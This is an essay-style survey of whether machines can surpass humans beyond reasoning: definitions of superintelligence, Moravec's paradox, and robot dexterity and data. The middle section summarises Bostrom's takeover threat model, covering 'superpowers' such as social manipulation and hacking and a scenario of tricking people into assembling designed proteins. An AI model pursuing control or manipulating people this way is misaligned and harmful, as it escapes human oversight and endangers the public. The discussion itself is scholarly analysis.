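# Superhuman AI beyond reasoning: movement, social and emotional skill, creativity and leadership

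## What it means to exceed humans at something other than reasoning

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually described as a machine, that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Discussion of it mostly concerns reasoning, such as proving theorems, writing programs and doing science. But people can also run over rough ground, thread needles, notice that a friend is upset, write songs and keep a divided committee working together. A machine that fell short at these things would not meet the usual definition, however well it reasoned. So it matters which of these things machines can come to do better than people, and which will be hardest.

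### Where the definitions draw the line

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has worded it in several ways. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect far ahead of the cleverest people "in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". He left open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects, and in some fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

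Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence alongside "book-smarts". His 2014 book of the same name gives the definition that most people now cite, that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (p. 22, quoted by the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study group).

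Neither the 1998 wording nor the 2014 one is limited to reasoning, though the word "cognitive" leaves it unclear whether physical skills count. Finding a proof is clearly cognitive, but whether catching a ball is depends on how much of the catch one attributes to the brain. Being superhuman at a task is much narrower than superintelligence. It means doing better than the best humans at that one task under stated conditions, and it implies nothing about any other task.

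Bostrom's definitions don't include a way to measure how far a system exceeds humans. Researchers who have proposed measures mostly write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, and they set different thresholds. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems by the share of people they outperform. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in it. A general system must reach a level on most tasks across a wide range to be graded at that level, and one at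 the top level is an artificial superintelligence.

That range consists of non-physical tasks, so by Morris and colleagues' standard, a machine could qualify as a superintelligence without being able to do anything physical. They noted that machines' physical abilities seemed to lag behind non-physical ones, and suggested that physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required for AGI. They do want the eventual test to include creativity and social intelligence.

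Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a lower bar in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, memory, vision and speed. They based the list on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They deliberately left out motor skill and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", though the theory can cover both. A version reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has sixteen broad abilities, including touch, the sense of one's own movement, and psychomotor skill. The closest ability to motor skill on Hendrycks and colleagues' list is "pointer fluency", the speed and accuracy with which a system moves a virtual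 mouse. Social skill appears mainly as theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, which they classify under reasoning.

A newer framework from Google DeepMind covers a wider range of human abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, including social cognition. It places motor control under "generation", next to speech and text, and mentions touch only in passing.

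### The skills in question

Motor control is the ability to turn sensory information into movement of a body or machine. A person crossing an icy street does this continuously and corrects most slips before noticing them. Burnell and colleagues distinguish motor control from planning, so deciding to jump a puddle counts as planning and clearing it counts as motor control. A machine can be good at motor control and poor at planning, or the reverse.

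Manipulation is grasping, moving, assembling and using objects, with hands or other grippers. The variety of the world matters more here, because objects slip, bend, break and block one another from view. Success therefore depends heavily on transfer, which means keeping a skill when the objects, the place or the task change. Some proposed tests of general intelligence require it. Morris and colleagues discuss one from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who suggested that a general AI should be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which is harder than cooking in a familiar one.

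Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. It overlaps with empathy, which can be cognitive (knowing what another person feels) or affective (feeling something in response). A good con artist has plenty of the first and may have none of the second. Tests can show whether a machine names an emotion correctly or writes a comforting reply, but they cannot settle whether it feels anything. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of a robot whose software classifies a person's smile and then runs a programmed set of motor actions to smile back. People readily see a feeling behind the robot's smile anyway. With chatbots, this habit is known as the Eliza effect, after an early program that played a psychotherapist.

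Social skill also covers how people use their understanding of others. Burnell and colleagues list cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion, which they define as the ability to influence attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. They add that deception and persuasion could count as harmful capabilities, depending on the context. A machine that exceeded humans at either might therefore be unwelcome.

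Creativity is harder to define. On one common account, a creative work is both novel and of high quality. Burnell and colleagues do not treat creativity as a separate faculty, partly because judgements of quality are subjective and vary by field, especially when the work has features nobody has seen before. They also point out that novelty and quality together could describe intelligent behaviour in general. They would instead measure components of creativity, such as knowledge, problem solving and the ability to produce many different ideas. This approach is reasonable but incomplete, because a system could have all of these components and still write dull novels.

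Leadership has the loosest definition of the five. It means, roughly, getting a group to settle on a direction and follow it through. It draws on judgement, persuasion and skill at reading people, and on being someone the group will accept as leader. None of the three AGI frameworks lists it as an ability. Morris and colleagues come closest, remarking in passing that emotional intelligence might relate to success as a chief executive.

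### How machines acquire skills

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of everything before it. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or checking programs rate highly. Chatbots are language models. The same model can also work as an agent when it is connected to a browser or other software, carrying out a task over many steps.

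Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program tries an action, something scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. Scoring is automatic when a rule, a simulator or another program determines success without human judgement. Whether a robot fell over is easier to score automatically than whether a eulogy was moving.

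Such training produces a policy, a program that maps what a robot or agent observes to what it does next. For a walking robot, the observations might be the angles of its joints and the tilt of its trunk. The policy turns these into a command for each motor many times a second.

A real robot would break long before it could learn to walk by falling over a million times, so engineers often train in simulation. They write a program that imitates the robot's body and the physics around it, run many copies at once and faster than real time, and let the policy fail there without damaging a robot. Then they load the policy onto the physical machine. The simulation never quite matches the real world, for example in friction or the small delays of motors, so a policy that works in the simulator can fail on the real robot. Another approach starts from a robot foundation model, a large model that developers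 pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular robot tasks.

### Four choices behind any claim that a machine beats people

A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplication because it multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level 0 of their scale, "No AI", but the example still illustrates four choices behind any comparison between machines and humans. People who announce that a machine has outperformed humans often make these choices without saying so.

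To say that an AI exceeds humans at something, one must first choose which humans to compare it with. A calculator beats schoolchildren, accountants and champions of mental arithmetic alike, but for most machines the verdict depends on whether the baseline is average people, professionals or the best in the world. Even careful researchers switch between these baselines. Morris and colleagues say that their percentiles refer to skilled adults, yet they rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as "expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, even though most people are not illustrators. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, observes that such a system could rank near the top of the scale, because 99% of people could not paint its images, or near the bottom, because it draws mutant hands that no human would.

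The "well-educated adult" that Hendrycks and colleagues use is a definite standard, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates their definition highly for that precision. "Expert" is vaguer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires developers who use an expert baseline to state the experts' field and their education or experience, since outsiders cannot otherwise interpret the comparison. Wei and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, that the methods behind claims of "super-human" performance are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support them. Even careful testers have trouble with "better than the best human", because someone they haven't tested might always be better. Burnell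 and colleagues note that it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum.

The breadth of the task matters just as much. A calculator beats people at multiplication, but if the task is to work out the cost of carpeting an L-shaped room, somebody has to measure the room and decide what to multiply. AI researchers have long narrowed tasks to suit their programs. Bostrom describes the "microworlds" of early AI, small and well-defined domains in which a program could demonstrate a limited version of an ability. In one from the 1970s, a simulated robot arm followed typed English instructions about simulated blocks. The methods often proved hard to extend to more varied or difficult problems, so a robot that beats people on one racetrack may not beat them on another.

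A comparison also depends on whether the two sides have equal sensors, speed and tools. A calculator receives its numbers through keys, while a person may have to read them in bad handwriting, and the calculator's advantage disappears if the person can use one too. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions and access to tools. They admit that this gets complicated. Crediting a model with what its attached software can do is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent, and a system that searches the internet during a history test shows how well it searches, not what it remembers.

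Comparing a machine with a person who has no tools is not always right either. Morris and colleagues would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the real alternative. Robots raise a similar question when they have cameras mounted around a room, motors stronger than muscle and reactions faster than nerves allow. Whether these count as part of the skill or as an unfair advantage depends on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer cares about the results, while someone studying motor control needs to know what produced them.

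The last choice is whether to test a system in a laboratory or in the world. A calculator that makes no errors in a quiet room can still give the wrong total in a busy shop, because a tired clerk types 1,000 instead of 100. Morris and colleagues suspected that DALL-E 2 might be "expert" in principle but only "competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. Burnell and colleagues insist that tests of separate faculties cannot replace trials in the setting where people will use a system. The gap between laboratory and real-world performance is probably wider for physical and emotional skills than for arithmetic, since real floors can be wet and people in distress often say that they are fine.

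### Four views on which skills come first

There are four main views on the order in which machines will master these skills. Some people believe general intelligence brings every other skill with it, a view reflected in Bostrom's list of the "superpowers" a superintelligence would have. Others expect bodily skill to come last, based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easiest for people is often hardest for machines. A third group thinks the order depends on feedback and data, with machines pulling ahead wherever examples are plentiful and a program can score success. Still others think certain kinds of excellence depend on being human, so a machine could match every word of a good friend or a trusted leader and still not give people what they wanted from one.

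## The view that general intelligence brings every other skill with it

Some researchers see reasoning, movement, charm and creativity in a machine as ways of choosing actions that lead to a goal, rather than as separate kinds of achievement. They expect a system that becomes good enough at choosing actions in general to become good at each of these, if necessary by building whatever it lacks. Nick Bostrom and the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold versions of this view. Its most precise expression is a mathematical definition of intelligence by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

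### One scale for every task

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed it mathematically.

The setup is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, which returns an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two tossed 50-cent coins and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

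An agent's score in one environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. Its overall score adds up V over every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Each environment μ gets a weight of 2 to the power of −K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For an agent π, the universal intelligence Υ is then:

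Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. The weighting favours agents that try simple explanations first.

The formula does not distinguish intellectual tasks from others. Catching a ball is an environment in which the observations are camera images and joint angles, the actions are motor commands, and the reward is 1 if the ball ends up in the hand. Winning over a crowd is another, in which the observations are faces and noise, the actions are words and gestures, and the reward is the share of the crowd that is persuaded. Legg and Hutter thought that "seemingly any sort of game, challenge, problem or test" would fit. In their view, creativity and emotion matter to the measure only if they affect performance. They expected creativity to affect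 it a good deal.

A high score requires breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI provably ends up performing as well as possible in any environment where a general agent could. This result is the closest this view has to a proof, because it means one procedure could in principle master every domain. But no computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. For the same reason, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

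Even in theory, the measure supports the view less than it first appears to. It scores ball-catching and oratory on one scale without showing that one mechanism could do both. Legg and Hutter would accept an impossibly large table of stored answers as intelligent if it performed well, so a collection of unrelated specialist programs would qualify too. The measure also gives less weight to tasks that take more bits to describe. Chess already counts for little for this reason, and a crowd of people presumably takes far more bits to describe, so an agent could score highly and still be hopeless with crowds.

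The coin game also shows that people can already reach the ceiling on some tasks. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time, and a child who notices this does as well as AIXI. Some real tasks may be similar. Nobody can button a shirt much better than a careful adult, and no speech will change the vote of someone who has already posted the ballot. A defender of the view can reply that low ceilings on small tasks rarely put a low ceiling on large ones, since a machine no better than a good shop assistant with any single customer could still serve a thousand at once. This is a good argument that the machine would be useful, but not that it would meet the definition of superintelligence, because in a domain with a low ceiling even a perfect machine would only equal the best people. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows a few such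 exceptions, but not many.

### Charisma as a product of the brain

A formula is unlikely to convince anyone who has met a brilliant mathematician with no social skills. Yudkowsky answers that people wrongly associate intelligence with a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, when they should think of humans compared with other animals. Early humans had no claws, venom or armour, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree, yet their descendants make steel and edit DNA. Bostrom made the same comparison in his 2009 essay, crediting human dominance to brains rather than muscles or teeth.

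Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars often do better than nerds. But they argue that charisma, like engineering skill, comes from processes in the brain, many of them unconscious. They use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, including an orator's power over an audience and a soldier's aim with a rifle.

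This argument works well against the idea that no machine could compute social skill. If a brain produces charm by processing information, a machine could too. But it doesn't follow that charm and proofs come from the same kind of processing. Psychologists have long disagreed about this, as Legg and Hutter recount. Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor called g. Howard Gardner instead proposed seven separate intelligences, including a bodily one and an interpersonal one. Many psychologists now accept a compromise, with g at the top of a hierarchy and more specialised abilities below it. But even a strong g would describe only people, whose brains all follow much the same design. A machine that learned from text and code might have quite different strengths.

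Critics of Bostrom's book have made a related complaint, that "intelligence" changes meaning during his argument. Sometimes it means the ability to do nearly everything a human mind can do, sometimes a single quantity that can rise as a machine improves itself, and sometimes skill at prediction and planning. Under the first meaning, a superintelligence has social skill by definition, but that doesn't show whether a superb planner would have any. Yudkowsky and Soares are open to the same complaint, since they define intelligence as the full set of abilities. The best reply is that the argument only requires a machine good enough at some things to acquire the rest, not a single quantity or a full set of skills at the start. The argument then depends on how the machine would acquire the skills it lacks.

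Having a skill also doesn't guarantee its usual results. *intelligence as privilege escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest. This is partly because charisma draws on abilities that people don't usually call intelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. But the post also suggests that voters often don't want a schemer as leader, and that power can't be fully transferred. A machine with all of a politician's skills might not inherit the politician's following.

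### Using some skills to get the others

Bostrom's account of how a machine would acquire what it lacks is in *Cognitive Superpowers*, a chapter of his 2014 book. He lists six abilities that would matter most to a machine trying to gain control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and getting people to do things
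- hacking, for taking over computers and money
- technology research, for inventing weapons, surveillance and other tools
- economic productivity, for earning money

Having one of these superpowers requires much more than beating the best human at a task. For the first, fifth or sixth, a machine must substantially exceed the rest of civilisation combined. For the other three, its skill must be high compared with that of the rivals, targets or security experts it faces. The six superpowers do not include skill at moving a body.

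Bostrom argues that a machine could start with only some of these skills. Intelligence amplification alone might be enough, because a machine that can improve its own mind can get better at handling people or breaking into computers. Strategizing and social manipulation together might also be enough. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises a similar point he makes earlier in the book about different kinds of superintelligence. A mind that is merely very fast and a mind that thinks in better ways would be good at different tasks at first, but each could build the other, so both could eventually do the same things.

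The machine would get physical tools through technology research. Bostrom illustrates this with a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a machine designs proteins and emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories. It then pays someone to mix the vials that arrive by courier, or tricks them into doing it. The mixture forms a crude microscopic factory that can build better ones. Only the design work would take superhuman ability, since human fraudsters already talk gullible strangers into following instructions. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence's "power resides in its brain, not its hands," since one accomplice could do the physical work for it.

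*Superintelligence 8*, another of the guides, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any spectacular result, so perhaps a supercomputer would be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse.

The history of science gives Davis some support. By one reader's informal count, in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, the number of major advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that experiments on it went from simple to extremely hard within a few years. Either way, extra brainpower produces less and less progress. A machine that tried to research its way to dexterity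 or charm might run into the same problem, though probably not straight away, because humans already show that both are possible at the human level.

### From a brain to a body

A machine that cannot catch a ball might still be able to build a robot that can. Designing the robot, writing a simulator and training a policy in it are mostly desk work, so a system that was good enough at programming and engineering could do them without any physical skill of its own.

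In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could also operate machinery. Jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering, he says, together demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He doesn't think hardware is the obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

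The weakest part of this argument is the step from doing remote work to controlling machinery. An animator can redo a bad frame, but dropping a glass can't be undone, and few remote jobs involve feeling that a screw has started to go in crooked. People can manage a lot with hooks and manipulators instead of good hands, but in every case the person in control had a lifetime's experience of handling objects.

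Another difficulty is that experiments and factories take time, however fast the machine thinks. Even in Yudkowsky's scenario, the machine has to wait for laboratories, the quickest of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround. Binder has tried to estimate how much this would matter for industry, using the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow. He estimates that if robots replaced all the workers, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it lacks the people to staff extra factories, whereas an automated economy could manufacture its own workers. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow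 twentyfold before more people were needed.

The start would be slower, because few of the necessary robots and factories exist. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought suggest that AI could begin without robots by directing human workers. Machines that can build copies of themselves would come next, followed by manufacturing with atomic precision. They think the case for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, and discuss doubling times as short as a week.

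If these estimates are roughly right, slow factories would hold a machine back by years, not generations. But Binder assumes that the robots can already do the work, so his tables cover how fast capable robots could multiply, not how to make a robot capable. Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who shared the interview on an online forum had a similar reservation. They thought Binder had shown that such an explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

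### The order this view implies

On this view, the important event is the arrival of a machine that can do research and engineering at least as well as people. Before then, a machine may be brilliant at one skill and useless at others, as Deep Blue was. Afterwards the remaining gaps should close quickly, whatever kind of skill they involve. Creativity should arrive with research ability, since invention is part of research. Social skills should follow soon, because a machine can practise them through a screen. Bodily skills should take a few years longer, because people or machines must first build the bodies.

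In a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He didn't say whom the AI would have to out-persuade or why persuasion would come first, so experiments on persuasion are better evidence than his forecast. The forecast also fits awkwardly with the view that general intelligence brings the other skills, because a machine that became the world's best persuader without superhuman general intelligence would have gained that skill some other way.

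The view is hard to test before AGI exists. Binder notes that AI has produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics and that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code, yet AI agents are still clumsy at running a small shop. A sceptic could take this as a sign that an AI can excel at some skills without gaining others. Binder can answer that today's systems are not close to AGI. The view would be much harder to defend if a machine could do all the engineering in robotics and still, after years of well-funded work, had not produced a robot as handy as a plumber.

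A weaker claim, that progress in one domain already helps in others, is easier to check. Binder points out that language models now direct robot arms and drones, and that researchers have used the general methods behind progress in language and vision to train robots to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But the folding robots are weaker evidence for the claim than a shared skill would be, because they share only a training method with language models. They learned to fold from recordings of people operating robots by remote control, not from anything a language model had learned about laundry.

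## The view that bodily skill comes last

Many roboticists would not be surprised that a robot has to learn folding from recordings of folding. They think people misjudge which skills are difficult, because the hardest ones take no conscious effort. Someone who struggles with long division can carry a full cup of tea up a dark staircase while holding a conversation. These roboticists expect machines to match people at mathematics, and probably at conversation, well before they match people at using their hands.

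Moravec's paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old.

### The argument from evolution

Moravec had seen the problem first-hand. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), he recalled that researchers began connecting computers to cameras and mechanical arms in about 1965. These computers were more powerful than those that had already done well at chess, geometry and calculus, but they could only sometimes find and grab a bright block on a dark table. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that retired in 1980, needed about 15 minutes of computing before each metre it moved and about five hours to cross a large room. People, by contrast, were slow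 at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, finishing in 1873, and went wrong after the 527th. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary, and it has three premises:

1. Natural selection built every human skill, and the longer it has worked on a skill, the better the brain has become at it.
2. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
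3. The more evolution has refined a skill, the harder it is for engineers to build a machine that does it equally well.

Perception and movement should therefore be harder to copy than mathematics or chess. Moravec estimated that just matching a human retina would take a billion calculations a second, as many as a leading supercomputer could then perform.

Old skills are also hard to put into words. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), an article by the robot-training company Physical Intelligence, compares programming a robot with telling someone how to play the violin. Even an expert's instructions are only a starting point, and a robot that has never held anything cannot follow "pick up the knife".

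The third premise is the weakest, because a skill's evolutionary age is at best a rough guide to how hard it is to automate. People and their ancestors have recognised faces and voices for millions of years, yet software now does both well. Animals walked long before any of them had hands that could use a tool, yet engineers have found it easier to teach robots to do backflips than to pour a drink. Judging other people's motives is also a very old skill, so the argument implies that AI will master persuasion late, as it will plumbing. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a separate objection. He thinks the paradox mostly describes which problems AI researchers have chosen to work on.

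Moravec didn't think the gap was permanent. In the preface to a later book (1998), he recalled forecasting in his 1988 book that a $10,000 personal computer would reach humanlike performance in forty years. The two main modern versions of the view explain the gap without relying on evolution, one by a lack of touch and the other by a lack of data.

### What a camera misses

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, made the case about touch in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He mainly criticized Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoid robots on video of people at work. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did tasks such as folding T-shirts.

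Brooks thinks such video leaves out much of what makes the workers dexterous. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation, which helps a person feel shapes and textures. Others detect the stretching of the skin or the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register length and tension, so people can also feel how hard they are pushing. A camera records none of this directly, so on video a hand holding an egg gently looks much like one about to break it.

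Brooks illustrates this with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long. This is one person doing one task, and she had a lifetime of practice with feeling in her fingers and presumably none without it. She still lit the match, so the videos show that touch helps a great deal, but not that the task is impossible without it.

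Brooks also argues that machines could learn speech, images and text from huge numbers of examples because engineers had already worked out how to capture each signal and which parts of it mattered. Engineers working on telephone networks had learned what a listener needs to understand a voice, and speech programs still begin by cutting sound into short frames and splitting it into frequency bands. Image programs keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, a design based on studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Writing already divides language into symbols. People had long been able to record all three kinds of signal and present them to someone elsewhere, but they cannot do this with touch, such as the feel of a handshake.

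The price of force sensors makes the shortage worse. According to Sacra's *Industrializing Data for Physical AI*, they often cost thousands of dollars each, while a set of cameras can cost about $12.

Several readers objected in the comments below Brooks's essay. One pointed out that sceptics had long thought machines could not master language without experiencing the things words refer to, yet language models did so from text alone. Perhaps enough video would likewise make up for the lack of touch. This is a serious objection, and Brooks writes that the success of language models made his head spin. But language models learn from text and produce text, while a robot trained on video has to produce forces, which video doesn't record.

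Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise the objects inside and pull out the right one. A third reader suggested that robots could use other sensors instead of human-like touch. Brooks said he did not object to that, and that he was arguing only that ordinary cameras would not be enough. This makes his claim much narrower than his title, since a company could meet his objection by adding sensors.

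### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned with the quantity of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, and it had taken many people and robots almost a year to make. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

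The first number is easy to check for text. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a program divides text. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. With 20 trillion tokens, the sum is:

- 20 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 = about 15.4 trillion words
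- 15.4 trillion words ÷ 300 a minute = about 51 billion minutes, or 855 million hours
- 855 million hours ÷ 8,766 hours in a year = about 97,500 years

So Goldberg's figure is about right for a reader who never sleeps. What it means for robots depends on three assumptions.

An hour of robot data may be worth less than an hour of reading, because a video of a gripper slowly approaching a cup contains little that is new from one frame to the next. But Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence prefers to compare robot data with the datasets that developers use for models of images and text together. In a remark quoted in Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, he put that gap at ten to a hundred times.

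Another assumption is that a capable robot needs as much data as a chatbot, though Goldberg suspects it needs more. At a panel described in 虎嗅网's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), the robotics researcher Peng Pai said that nobody can yet verify or refute estimates of how much data robots need, and that many are just converted from language models' token counts. He added that a model might learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres of driving on an empty road but could learn a lot from one plastic bag at a busy market junction.

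The last assumption, that people will go on collecting data at the 2025 rate, has already turned out to be false.

### Getting more data

A robot can practise in simulation without anyone recording anything. This works well for flying, walking and backflips, but Goldberg calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Contact depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape that are hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) describes his example of a robot that pushed a bottle across a table in exactly the same way every time, but the bottle always stopped in a slightly different place. Simulators have improved since then, and *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an article from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that they now help researchers teach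 robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. But gears are easier to simulate than a wet sponge, because they are rigid and come with exact drawings.

Remote-controlled demonstrations avoid the problem because the physics is real. A person moves a robot through a task with hand controls while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. The model then learns to predict the next movement from what the robot sees. Potter points out that every recording takes a robot and a person, that the operator often cannot feel what the robot touches, and that only some of the recordings are useful for training. Goldberg complained in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data. But many people can work at once. About 44,000 operators working 2,000 hours a year could record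 100,000 years of data in a decade, if all of it were usable. Companies and governments have started on a much smaller scale. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) describes a training centre where more than 150 robots practise household, shop, factory and medical tasks.

Wearable and handheld recorders make it possible to collect training data without a robot. Xiaomi (2026) trained its latest model on recordings of people doing tasks with handheld grippers in more than 1,700 kinds of setting, plus a smaller amount of data from real robots. Other projects record bare hands. *EgoScale* (2026) used over 20,000 hours of human video and found a log-linear relationship between the amount of data and the error in predicting hand movements. The real robot was more dexterous when this error was lower. This is good evidence that human video transfers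 to robots, which counts against the strongest reading of Brooks. But a log-linear relationship also means that each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the data again.

NVIDIA's Human-1M collection combines first-person video with head and hand tracking. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, notes that such recordings still lack data on touch and the turning forces at each joint. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has tried to capture more with a glove that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records touch through its sensors.

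Goldberg prefers robots that collect data while they earn money. Engineers would use conventional methods to make a robot reliable enough to sell, then train it further on what it records at work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset in his comparison, but all of it comes from similar work, so it would be of limited help to a robot making beds.

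The largest data collections of 2026 are much bigger than any Goldberg could use for comparison. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Riemann hopes to reach a million hours of data by the end of the year. Generalist AI, another robotics company, announced its GEN-1 model in April.

| Collection | Hours | Years | What it contains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
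| NVIDIA, Human-1M | 1,000,000 (100,000 public) | 114 | Human video with head and hand tracking | O’Shei |
| Generalist AI, GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 | Real-world physical tasks | Generalist AI |
| Riemann-1.0 | 232,000 | 26 | Robot training data | 量子位 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 | 11 | Handheld grippers, no robot | Xiaomi |
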